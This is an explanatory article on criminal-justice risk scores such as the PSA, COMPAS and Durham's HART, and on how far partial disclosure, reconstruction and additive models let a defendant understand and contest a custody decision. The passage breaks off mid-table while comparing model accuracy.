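# Explaining risk scores in criminal justice, and whether a partial explanation is enough for custody decisions

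## Risk scores, custody decisions and what an explanation is for

A risk assessment tool, or risk tool, is a statistical model or points scale that uses facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to offend again or miss a court date. Police, courts, prisons and probation services use the scores to inform decisions on arrest, bail, sentence and release. The inputs are the facts the tool uses, such as age or number of earlier convictions. The predicted outcome is the recorded event whose likelihood the tool estimates, such as a new arrest within two years. Agencies then usually sort the scores into brackets, as the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* described in 2019. These brackets are called risk bands and are typically low, medium and high.

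Some risk tools are black boxes, either because they are trade secrets or because they involve so many calculations that nobody can follow them. A person who faces custody partly because of a score has an obvious interest in knowing where it came from, but agencies and vendors often give only part of the answer: a list of inputs, the share of the score that each input accounts for, or the tool's error rates. Partial transparency means disclosure of this kind without the whole model, its data and its software.

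### Where the scores enter

Risk scores are used at nearly every stage of a criminal case. After an arrest, police may use one to choose between prosecution and a diversion programme, as Durham Constabulary in England did with a tool named HART. Judges use scores to help decide whether to release someone before trial and under what conditions. At sentencing, the best-known American example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. Prisons use scores to set security levels and housing, as Catalonia does with RisCanvi. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, notes that automated classification in prisons also affects access to services and preparation for release. Parole boards use scores too, and the guidelines in the Pennsylvania Code and Bulletin draw on the LSI-R, a questionnaire-based scale from 0 to 54 on which 0 to 19 is low risk. Probation services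 use scores to decide how closely to supervise people in the community.

*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, sorts 95 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) into five categories: risk assessment and prediction; surveillance, monitoring and identification; analysis and decision support; operations and case management; and training, treatment and services. It defines AI broadly enough to include simple points scales. Five of the 95 uses concern the risk that an individual poses: pretrial risk, recidivism (reoffending), violence, misconduct in prison, and breach of supervision. The taxonomy tags each use for transparency as "Explainable", "Partially Explainable" or "Black Box". Court scheduling software is tagged "Explainable", but none of the five individual risk uses is. Four are "Partially Explainable", and recidivism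 prediction spans "Partially Explainable" and "Black Box".

Warren and colleagues compiled these tags from a scan of literature and documented deployments, which included pilots and research projects. Each tag describes a kind of use rather than a single product, so the tags are a poor guide to any particular tool. For example, pretrial risk tools as a class are tagged "Partially Explainable", but the class includes a scale that anyone can calculate on paper using the published tables.

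### One person's score

That scale is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use at the bail stage. Its developers fitted it to about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. It uses nine inputs to predict three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for violence.

Daniel, an invented man, is 21. Police have arrested him for a non-violent felony while he has another charge pending, and he has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour, a minor offence. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), an explanatory leaflet by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that maintains the tool.

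| Input | Daniel | New-arrest points | Failure-to-appear points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | 2 | not used |
| Charge pending at arrest | yes | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | yes | 1 | 1 (any conviction) |
| Earlier felony conviction | no | 0 | – |
| Earlier violent conviction | no | 0 | not used |
| Missed court date, past two years | no | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date, longer ago | no | not used | 0 |
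| Earlier sentence to incarceration | no | 0 | not used |
| **Total points** | | **6 of 13** | **2 of 7** |
| **Score on the 1 to 6 scale** | | **4** | **3** |

The ninth input, whether the current offence is violent, counts only towards the violence calculation. Daniel has two points in that calculation, and a warning flag appears at four.

Turning Daniel's scores into a probability requires following people with the same scores and counting what happens to them. Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, did this for 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico in which the defendant spent some time at liberty before the case closed. Court records showed a new arrest during that time for about 8 per cent of people with a new-arrest score of 1, 23 per cent of those with a 4, and 30 per cent of those with a 6. In 1,862 cases the defendant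 had exactly Daniel's pair of scores, and 361 of those cases, or 19 per cent, involved a new arrest. That figure describes the group, and a judge cannot tell from the calculation whether Daniel resembles the defendants in those 361 cases or those in the other 1,501. The Partnership on AI regards this step from group to individual as a fundamental problem that better data would not remove.

Local policy determines the last step, from score to consequence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells each jurisdiction to draw up its own grid matching pairs of scores to release conditions, and acknowledges that officials will not know their local success rates when they first do this. Daniel's scores of 4 and 3 put him on monitoring level 3 of 4 in Bernalillo County. In the City of New Orleans grid, they mean risk level 3 of 5. In the *Sample Release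 Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department in California, they mean Level 1, the lowest, which consists of the conditions required by statute and court date reminders. Policy can also bypass the scores. Under the Arizona Courts' instructions, certain charges or a violence flag lead to a recommendation of maximum conditions before anyone consults the grid.

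According to the Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research guide, detention should not appear in these grids because the law determines who is eligible for it. Bernalillo's grid nevertheless had boxes marked for detention or release with maximum conditions, and nearly 18 per cent of the cases that Severson and Ferguson studied fell into them. In April 2023 the county renamed these boxes monitoring level 4, but did not change the supervision or the points a judge would see.

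### The statistical terms

Many risk tools begin as a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the predicted outcome, the x's are the inputs, the b's are the weights, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Severson and Ferguson fitted such a model and found that each extra step on the six-step new-arrest scale multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.33. A person with a 20 per cent chance of a new arrest has odds of 0.25. One step up the scale raises the odds to 0.33, a chance of 25 per cent.

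A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. One branch might cover people under 23 with a pending charge. If 30 of the 100 people on that branch in the training data had a new arrest, the estimate for the next person there is 30 per cent. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. If 150 of 500 trees vote for a new arrest, the forest's estimate is also 30 per cent. Each tree is easy to follow on its own, but 500 together are hard to follow.

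Three measures describe how well a tool performs, and they come apart more often than one might expect.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For new arrests in Bernalillo, the AUC was about 0.64, so the tool would rank about 64 in 100 such pairs correctly. The grading scheme that Severson and Ferguson use counts this as "good", so a vendor who calls a tool "good" may mean an AUC of only about 0.64.

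Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match the rates later observed. Of 100 people given a 30 per cent chance of an outcome, for example, about 30 should have it. The grid from Calaveras County lists a 68 per cent chance of staying arrest-free for a score of 4, which implies 32 arrests per 100 people. In Bernalillo County, 23 per 100 defendants with that score were arrested. The gap is wider at a score of 6, where the grid implies 53 arrests per 100 and Bernalillo recorded 30. The two populations differ, and half of the Bernalillo defendants were at liberty for about 50 days or less, so the comparison does not show that either county made an error. It does show that the probability attached to a score applies to a particular place and period, and should be checked before anyone uses it elsewhere.

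The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool marks as high risk. The PSA has no official line for "high", so suppose that Bernalillo drew one at a new-arrest score of 5. On Severson and Ferguson's counts, the label would cover 32 per cent of the people who went on to have a new arrest and 18 per cent of those who did not. With the line at 4, it would cover 61 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. Daniel would be high risk only with the line at 4, though his inputs, the weights and the probability would be the same in both cases. Statistics can measure this trade-off, but choosing a line also requires a judgement about how many needless restrictions one avoided arrest is worth.

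A tool can be equally well calibrated for two groups and still have very different false positive rates. Suppose that in both groups, 60 per cent of people marked high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those marked low risk. If the tool marks 50 of 100 people in group A as high risk, 20 of the 60 people who do not reoffend are marked high risk, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. If it marks 20 of 100 people in group B as high risk, the rate is 8 of 72, or 11 per cent. Chohlas-Wood, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2020, traces much of the argument over racial bias in COMPAS to this difference.

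### Published, readable, explained

People who call for "transparency" may want any of three things, and a tool can have one without the others.

A model is published if outsiders can obtain its formula, its weights and its rules for turning points into scores. It is readable if a person can follow the whole calculation. A score is explained if the person it concerns learns what produced it in their case. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes transparency, which lets citizens and their representatives inspect the logic of decisions, from explainability, which gives the affected person reasons they can contest.

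The PSA meets all three criteria. Its tables are public, the arithmetic is addition, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires every court report to show the person's result on each of the nine inputs along with the three scores. But an agency could publish every branch of a 500-tree random forest online without helping defendants understand their scores. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that even hand-written rules can be too hard to follow when there are thousands of them. A vendor can also keep a very simple formula secret. A black-box model can come with an explanation of an individual score, such as a statement that age contributed most, but the defendant cannot tell whether the statement accurately describes the model. Publication can also be incomplete. The formula for the prison-release tool OxRec is public, but the software that produces the scores is not.

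### What an explanation is for

How much explanation is enough depends on what the person wants to use it for. In a custody case, an explanation has at least five possible uses, which require different information.

The simplest use of an explanation is to correct a wrong fact. Suppose the court had dismissed Daniel's pending charge a week before his arrest, but the database still listed it as pending. Without that charge, his new-arrest points fall from 6 to 3 and his failure-to-appear points from 2 to 1. His scores become 3 and 2, and in Bernalillo he drops from monitoring level 3 to level 1. To catch the mistake, he needs only the values that went into the calculation. He does not need the weights, although his lawyer could use them to see which mistakes are worth pursuing. The Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research requirements ban scoring by hand, which protects him against arithmetic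 errors but not against errors in the record.

Disputing a weight takes more, because it requires local outcome data as well as knowledge of the weight. Daniel has two points for being under 23. In Bernalillo, however, Severson and Ferguson found a correlation of −0.016 between the age input and new arrests, indistinguishable from zero, and their earlier study had found a similarly weak link. Without those two points, Daniel's score would be 3, which means monitoring level 2. His lawyer would have a reasonable argument, but not a conclusive one. Young people have had less time to build up a record, so age might still matter among people with similar records, and a simple correlation would miss that. However, a random forest that took the other inputs into account also ranked age among the least useful, which supports Daniel's case.

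An input may predict well and still be something a court ought not to hold against anyone. A defendant needs only a list of the inputs to object to one as irrelevant. Eric Loomis, whose challenge to the use of COMPAS in his sentencing reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, never saw the formula, but he knew that it included gender and argued that this was discrimination. The court rejected the argument on the ground that gender made the tool more accurate. Chohlas-Wood takes the case as evidence that even limited disclosure lets people contest a tool. That seems right, but Loomis could say little in reply to the court because, without the model, he could not work out how much difference gender had made to his own score.

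Detecting discrimination is a different task, because no single person's explanation can reveal it. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the PSA does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography, but leaving out those inputs doesn't show how the tool performs for different groups. In Bernalillo, the violence flag had an AUC of 0.53 for Black defendants, close to guessing, and 0.59 for white defendants. Severson and Ferguson do not treat the difference as established, because with only 1,690 cases involving Black defendants the margins of error overlap. A rule that is easy to understand can also discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a benefits rule that turns away anyone out of work for more than six months, and so excludes women on maternity leave. To detect discrimination, an investigator needs outcomes by group for many people,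 which a defendant's own printout does not contain.

The fifth use, review on appeal, needs a record, because an explanation that satisfied everyone at the hearing is no help to a higher court if it isn't in the file. The record must show the input values, the scores, the version of the tool, the grid in force that day (in Bernalillo, the one from before April 2023 or the one after) and how the score figured in the first judge's decision. Warren and colleagues recommend that courts disclose in their findings when an AI recommendation informed the outcome, and that defence lawyers have access to information about every AI tool used in a client's case.

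The PSA can serve most of these purposes because its tables are public and independent researchers have tested it on local cases. With many other tools, the defendant gets only a risk band and perhaps a list of inputs or a ranking of the ones that mattered most. The question is which of the five purposes such a partial explanation can serve in a custody decision.

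## Finding out whether secrecy or size stops a score from being read

When a person asks how a tool produced their score and gets no useful answer, the first step is to find out why. The agency may never have disclosed that it uses the tool, the vendor may be keeping the formula secret, or the model may be so large that even the complete formula would be little help. A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, but the order helps much less when the problem is the model's size. Nobody will ask for such an order without knowing that a score exists.

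In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell made a similar distinction between deliberate secrecy and the opacity that comes from the scale and complexity of machine learning. She added a third source of opacity, most people's lack of technical training. An expert witness can make up for that lack, but only with access to the model.

### Tools that agencies have not declared

A 2023 California law requires the California Department of Technology to list, every year, the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. These are systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those in criminal justice. The first list, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), was empty. Of 204 agencies, 198 had replied, including the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation. The second list, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*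 (2026), has six systems in use, three of them in the corrections department. One of those three is COMPAS, which the corrections department had used for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

The technology department attributed the difference between the two years to closer questioning. In the first year, its chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters for *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* that he knew only what agencies reported and that they were responsible for interpreting the law. In the second year, staff interviewed the agencies that reported a high-risk system. Those interviews still depended on an agency reporting a system first, so a blank entry is weak evidence that no score exists. A defence lawyer would do better to ask the prison or court directly.

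Another of the three corrections systems is the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), which uses age, gender and criminal record to estimate the likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release, and gives a result from 1 to 5. The tool was publicly documented. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA)*, a federal profile, describes it as a non-proprietary 22-item scale developed in 2009, and *California Static Risk Assessment*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, refers to it by name. Yet anyone who relied on the 2025 list would have concluded that California prisons used no such score.

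The California Department of Technology reports that a CSRA score of 5 excludes a prisoner from the state's community re-entry programmes and means "High Control" supervision on parole. Parole staff also use the score in two other calculations. One combines it with the severity of a parole violation to suggest a sanction, and the other combines it with facts such as housing and employment to recommend whether to keep the person on parole or discharge them. Someone who contests either recommendation may therefore have to trace it back to a score from years earlier. If the criminal record is wrong, the corrections department cannot change the automated score, and the person must appeal to the county that reported the record.

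### COMPAS and its missing weights

Northpointe, which became Equivant in 2017, introduced COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998, and agencies have since used it on more than a million people. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 COMPAS scales in five categories. The software calculates a raw score and converts it into a decile from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A decile shows where a person ranks in a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending.

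Much of the information comes from a questionnaire with 137 parts. According to Vice's *California Bill Would Mandate 'Crime Prediction' Algorithms Instead of Cash Bail* (2020), it covers whether a person's friends or relatives have been arrested, and whether the person thinks somebody who is hungry has a right to steal. The person being assessed hears the questions but does not learn which answers count towards which score, or by how much.

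Northpointe does disclose something. Its guide for practitioners gives this equation for the violent reoffending score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, reproduce:

violent risk score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

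Each w stands for a weight, and the guide gives no values. The minus signs show that being older lowers the score, as does being older at first arrest. A defendant can see whether each input raises or lowers the score, but not whether one more violent incident outweighs being ten years older. In Daniel's PSA result, by contrast, anyone can see that his pending charge added three points and his age added two.

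Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe wrote in 2020 that every agency using the company's tools already has full access to the risk variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin and colleagues replied that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. In Wisconsin, where the Loomis ruling allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, the report to the judge must carry a notice that the vendor's claim of secrecy prevents disclosure of how the factors are weighed. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett pointed out that the judge then understands the calculation no better than the defence does. If Northpointe's statement is accurate, a public agency already has the missing information, and the dispute is only about who else may read it.

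Because COMPAS is secret, it is unclear what type of model it uses. Kent and colleagues say that it uses machine learning methods, which make it harder to follow. Rudin and colleagues understood Northpointe to be describing a logistic regression on a few transformed inputs. If they are right, a person with the weights and a calculator could reproduce a score, and only secrecy stops it from being read.

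One non-commercial reason to withhold weights is to stop defendants from gaming the score. Kent and colleagues note that people who know what triggers a high-risk label could conceal or manipulate those facts. This argument has some force for interview answers about attitudes or friends, but very little for age or past arrests, which a defendant cannot alter. At most, it supports withholding part of the formula.

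California's corrections department, which describes COMPAS as a tool for assessing needs such as treatment for substance abuse, has tried a different remedy. It told the California Department of Technology that it avoids relying on a single "black box" by checking whether COMPAS and the CSRA agree. Agreement may be mildly reassuring, but it doesn't explain either result. Both tools draw on the criminal record, so a false entry there could raise both scores and make them agree.

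### What outsiders could test without the formula

In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants later reoffended. As Kent and colleagues summarise the result, the tool produced more false positives for Black defendants and more false negatives (low ratings for people who then reoffended) for white defendants. Northpointe replied that the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

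That reply is mathematically sound, because even a calibrated tool can have unequal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates, as with groups A and B earlier. But a Black defendant who would not have reoffended was still more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk, and whether the law should tolerate that for the sake of calibration is an ethical question. The reply also leaves open whether the recorded rates of reoffending reflect behaviour or policing.

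Both sides could make this part of the argument from scores and outcomes alone, without the weights, and outsiders can study that data whenever someone releases it. Outsiders have more trouble establishing what the score depends on. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica made a mistake in trying to do this, and that the model's secrecy makes such mistakes likely.

The mistake they have in mind concerns age. Suppose that a tool adds many points for people in their late teens, and that these points fall away quickly by the mid-twenties and slowly after that. An analyst who assumes that the points fall by the same amount every year will underestimate how many the youngest defendants receive for their age. If one racial group is younger on average, its members will have unexplained extra points, and the analyst may put these down to race when they came from age. The result looks like evidence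 that the tool treats race itself as a risk factor. (It would still be true that the group had higher scores, and a court might still object to that.)

### Rebuilding the score from outside

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her two co-authors tried to recover the formula from the Florida data. Their method assumes that the raw score is a sum of one part that depends on age and other parts that depend on criminal history and the remaining inputs. If those other parts mostly add points, they add almost nothing for the people with the lowest scores at each age. Those lowest scores therefore show how the age part changes with age.

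Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lowest raw score is −1.0 among people aged 20, −1.8 at 30, −2.2 at 40 and −2.4 at 50. The drop is 0.8 over the first ten years, then 0.4, then 0.2, so the age part of the score is a curve rather than a single weight multiplied by age. For a 30-year-old with a raw score of −0.5, subtracting the age part leaves −0.5 − (−1.8) = 1.3, which must come from criminal history and everything else. An analyst can repeat the subtraction for every defendant and study what is left.

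In the real data, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS scores follow a curve with age, whereas the practitioner's guide implies a straight line. Jackson and Mendoza answered that the guide's description was informal and that transformations of the inputs were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably found it odd to call an equation informal, since practitioners and reporters could easily take it literally. They also read the answer as a sign that COMPAS may transform age. The reconstruction seems to have worked on this point, because it exposed a gap between the published description and the scores, and the vendor did not defend the linear description.

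Other criticisms were more damaging. Northpointe said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, the lower edge of the remaining scores became clearer, and they concluded that cleaner records might allow someone to recover the role of criminal history too. Northpointe also objected that the models without age still included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age. The researchers replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. Yet Northpointe's own equation for the violent score includes it. Its weight might be small, or its effect might be hard to separate from those of age and criminal history, and the researchers could not tell which from the Florida data.

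The general reoffending score also draws on scales for vocation and education and for substance abuse, which the researchers lacked the data to calculate. This seriously limits anyone's ability to check a particular person's result. If a defendant's score is much higher than expected from their age and record, an outsider can't tell whether the difference comes from their questionnaire answers or from a clerical error, like the mistaken entry in the COMPAS assessment of the New York prisoner Glenn Rodriguez.

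Reconstruction also needs thousands of other people's scores, and it describes only the version one county used at one time. Several formulas could fit the same Florida scores but disagree about a defendant in Wisconsin. Even a perfect copy of a formula would not show whether staff had chosen the right scale. Rudin and colleagues report that Broward County used the parole score for pretrial decisions. Rudin and colleagues favour abandoning secret formulas, partly because simple public models predict about as well. In 2020 they welcomed signs that Northpointe was trying to publish its model under a patent, but in 2026 Kent and colleagues still described the source code as a trade secret.

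### HART and its 4.2 million decision points

Size was the main obstacle to reading scores from HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool. Sheena Urwin, who was a senior member of staff at Durham Constabulary, explains in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016) that custody officers in England and Wales decide whether to hold a suspect, release them on bail, prosecute them or divert them from court. According to the University of Cambridge, its researchers installed HART at the constabulary in mid-2016 to support these decisions. Lawrence Sherman, one of the Cambridge criminologists, suggested in the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* that HART could inform decisions to keep a suspect in custody for a few more hours, grant bail before a charge, or remand them after one.

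The best-documented use was selecting people for Checkpoint, a scheme that suspends prosecution for four months. According to Durham Constabulary's *Application for Goldstein Award*, each person signs a contract, which may require sessions on problems such as addiction or debt, and a "navigator" supports them. They avoid a conviction if they complete the contract but can be prosecuted if they break it. Entry required a moderate HART forecast, so people forecast as high or low risk were ineligible. In a trial with 356 moderate-risk people, 35 per cent of the Checkpoint group reoffended within two years, against 48 per cent of the comparison group. The forecast could therefore affect both a person's criminal record and their chance of reoffending.

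HART is a random forest trained on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, each with a two-year follow-up. Most of its 34 inputs describe past offending, and the others include age, gender and area of residence. Unlike the bands in COMPAS, each of HART's three bands forecasts a different outcome over the next two years. High risk means a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual crime. Moderate risk means only a less serious offence, not a medium probability of a serious one, and low risk means no new offence.

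The forest contains more than 4.2 million decision points. Reading one every second for eight hours a day would take about 146 days, whereas Daniel's lawyer could check his nine PSA inputs in a few minutes. Even reading every decision point would not be enough, because the effect of each one depends on those before it. HART has no single weight for age, for example. A question about whether the suspect is over 25 may appear in thousands of places. A "yes" might lead towards a high forecast in one branch, which only people with several recent arrests reach, and towards a low forecast in another.

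In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) therefore argued that publishing the whole model was possible but would help very little. They thought readers would need a huge amount of time and effort to understand it, and saw vast potential for misunderstanding and deliberate misrepresentation. Two of the four, Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes of Cambridge, had worked on HART, so they knew the model well and also had an interest in how the public received it.

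They were right that publication would not help a suspect or custody officer read the forest, but they underrated how much it would help experts, who can test a model without reading it. A statistician with a working copy could enter a suspect's details, change the postcode and see whether the forecast changed. As far as Kent and colleagues know, HART's source code is not public, so outsiders faced secrecy as well as the model's size.

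Durham Constabulary chose how heavily to penalise each kind of error during training, and even someone who followed every branch of the model would not see that choice. The force most wanted to avoid a low forecast for someone who went on to commit a serious offence, and Urwin puts the rate of that error at 2 per cent. Avoiding it meant accepting more of what the developers called cautious errors, in which the tool overstated a person's risk. A suspect may therefore have received a high forecast partly because of the force's view about which mistakes were worse, and no list of facts about the suspect would reveal that.

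### How accurate HART was

The first test on new data used 14,882 custody events from 2013. Oswald and colleagues report that HART put people in the right band 62.8 per cent of the time, down from 68.5 per cent on the data used to build it. Some loss is normal, but the fall was much steeper among people who went on to commit a serious offence. HART identified 72.6 per cent of them in the original data and only 52.7 per cent in the new data, where it gave the rest a moderate or low forecast. This is compatible with Urwin's 2 per cent if, as seems likely, most of the rest were in the moderate band, but a force that quoted only the 2 per cent would make HART look better than it was.

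Officers recorded their own predictions whenever they used HART, and in early results these agreed with HART's forecasts in 55.5 per cent of cases. The officers tended to avoid the extremes and chose moderate risk 61.4 per cent of the time. An officer would most want to know the reasons for a forecast when they disagree with it, because they may have information that the tool lacks. HART had no access to other forces' records or to national police databases.

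Thompson's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (2022) reported that HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent for people brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* compared this with flipping a coin. The comparison understates HART's accuracy, since a random choice among three bands would be right only a third of the time. Still, HART was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the officers, which is a small gain for a model that nobody in the custody suite could follow.

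### The postcode dispute

One of HART's inputs was a set of marketing profiles. In April 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch revealed that Durham had paid the credit reference company Experian for Mosaic, a product that sorts British postcodes and households into 66 types (*Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions*, 2018). The types included "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". According to Big Brother Watch (2019), the underlying information covered family composition, names linked to ethnicity, benefits, health data and exam results.

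In the BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, Urwin replied that the force worked with Experian to understand local communities better, and that custody sergeants made the final decision. Experian said the information came largely from surveys and public data and that it tried to avoid stereotypes. On postcodes generally, HART's creators told a parliamentary inquiry that living in a particular area had no direct effect on the result, because the model combined that fact with all the other predictors in thousands of ways (quoted in ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements*).

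The statement is a fair description of a random forest, but it would apply equally to any of the 34 inputs, including the number of past offences. It leaves out how much postcode mattered. Two suspects with identical records and different addresses could still have received different forecasts, and the public could not tell from the statement how often that happened. Because the model was so large, an accurate answer could give the public almost no information. The developers were more candid in their research, where they acknowledged that using postcodes risked a feedback loop between police attention and arrests.

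Durham dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the exposé, although Big Brother Watch learned this only through a long freedom of information dispute. A list of inputs was enough to start a public argument and get one input removed, but it didn't show whether Mosaic had changed anyone's forecast or help people already assessed to challenge theirs.

According to figures Fair Trials later obtained, Durham assessed 12,200 people, many of them more than once, and 3,292 assessments came out as high risk. Fair Trials could not establish whether those people ever learned that a model had played a part. The force stopped using HART in September 2020 according to Thompson, though Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues give 2021. It cited the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to comply with ethical and legal oversight. Such a model needs to be explained and validated again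 after every refresh, and Durham evidently decided that this took too many resources.

### The ALGO-CARE checklist

Oswald and colleagues wanted police forces to be able to try unproven tools for a limited time and under controlled conditions, but to keep algorithms out of some decisions entirely, such as those affecting the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial. For other decisions, they proposed a checklist called ALGO-CARE, in which each letter stands for a group of questions.

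| Item | What the police force should ask |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does a human officer keep the discretion to decide? |
| Lawful | What policing purpose justifies the tool, and is the intrusion on privacy necessary and proportionate? |
| Granularity | Are the categories detailed enough for the purpose, and are the data sound and recent? |
| Ownership | Does the force have the rights it needs to access, use and amend the source code? Do contracts limit scrutiny? |
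| Challengeable | How will the force audit the tool for bias and notify the people affected? |
| Accuracy | Can the force validate the tool periodically and justify its rates of false positives and negatives? |
| Responsible | Is the use fair, transparent, accountable and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Is there appropriate information about the decision rules and the impact of each factor? Can an expert explain and justify the tool? |

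The ownership questions address secrecy at the right time, because a force can insist on access to the code before it signs a contract, whereas a defendant who asks years later has to overcome a trade secret claim. However, the checklist sets no standard that the answers must meet. A force can answer that notification is inappropriate in its context, or that the available information is adequate, and still consider that it has followed the procedure.

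The first question under "explainable" uses a gravity matrix as its comparison, which is the scale English police already use to rate the seriousness of an offence. An officer can read the effect of each factor directly from this scale. HART has no equivalent, because the effect of one input depends on the other 33. The comparison in the second question is between the data scientist and a forensic pathologist. This is helpful if it includes the defence, which can instruct its own pathologist to examine the same body and so would also need its own data scientist with access to the same model.

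The closest equivalent to a gravity matrix for a random forest is a partial dependence plot, which shows how the model's forecasts change on average as one input varies. Urwin's thesis includes two of Barnes's plots, one for age at first offence and one for age at the current offence. Such plots can show a police force whether being young generally raises the forecast, but not how much age contributed to the forecast for a particular 21-year-old in custody.

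## Splitting a score into the contributions of its inputs

An analyst has to divide a 21-year-old's score into parts, one for each input, to say how much his age contributed. On a points scale, the parts are the points assigned to each input. With a random forest, the analyst must first choose a rule for dividing the score, and two sensible rules can give different answers for the same person.

### Additive models

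In an additive model, each input adds an amount that does not depend on the other inputs, and the score is the sum. Daniel's 6 new-arrest points on the PSA are the sum of 3 for the pending charge, 2 for his age and 1 for the misdemeanour. In a logistic regression, an input's contribution is its weight times its value. The contributions add up in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), not in the probability p.

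Contributions in log-odds are awkward to read in court because their effect on the probability depends on the person's starting risk. Sun and Shen (2026), in *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints*, give the example of a defendant whose three earlier convictions add 0.8 to the log-odds and whose steady job subtracts 0.3. Adding 0.8 multiplies anyone's odds by about 2.2, which raises a 5 per cent risk to about 10 per cent and a 50 per cent risk to about 69 per cent. A court report that lists contributions in log-odds should therefore also give the starting probability.

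A single weight cannot capture a curved effect like the one that Rudin and colleagues found for age in COMPAS scores. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The contribution of age to a person's score is the height of the age curve at that person's age, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explains. If the agency printed the curves, a lawyer could measure each input's contribution with a ruler.

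What a GAM cannot represent is a combination that matters more than its parts. Suppose that a tool gives these risks (the numbers are invented):

| | Fewer than three earlier arrests | Three or more earlier arrests |
|---|---|---|
| **25 or over** | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Under 25** | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Starting from 0.20, youth alone adds 0.10 and arrests alone add 0.20. If the tool just added these, the score for someone with both would be 0.50, but it is 0.80, so the combination adds another 0.30. Statisticians call this an interaction. A GAM can include interactions through extra terms for pairs of inputs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). The split is still exact, but it now has a part that belongs to neither input on its own.

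Pair terms are also harder to read because each one is a surface rather than a curve. *BAM* (2026) warns that the shapes can be too complex to interpret intuitively. Seven inputs make 21 possible pairs, and HART's 34 inputs would make 561, so developers usually keep only the pairs that improve the predictions.

To split an additive score, the defence needs the person's input values and the model's weights or curves, so the agency has to publish the model or hand it over. The contributions then serve four of the five purposes of an explanation. The defence can see how much a wrong entry affected the score, find a weight it may want to dispute, and see how much an objectionable input counted. An appeal court can repeat the calculation from the file. The fifth purpose, checking for discrimination, still requires data on many people.

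### An additive model of the COMPAS data

Sun and Shen fitted a GAM with pair terms to the Broward County records that ProPublica published. Removing traffic offences and records with faulty dates left 6,172 defendants. They trained the model on the 4,629 whom the county assessed between January 2013 and June 2014, and tested it on the 1,543 assessed in the following six months. The seven inputs were age, sex, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, adult convictions, and the degree and category of the current charge. Sun and Shen allowed at most ten pairs. They also forced the age curve to fall and the convictions curve to rise, which anyone reading the model can see and question.

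The model's AUC for reoffending within two years was 0.71. Sun and Shen set it beside seven alternatives:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.71 |
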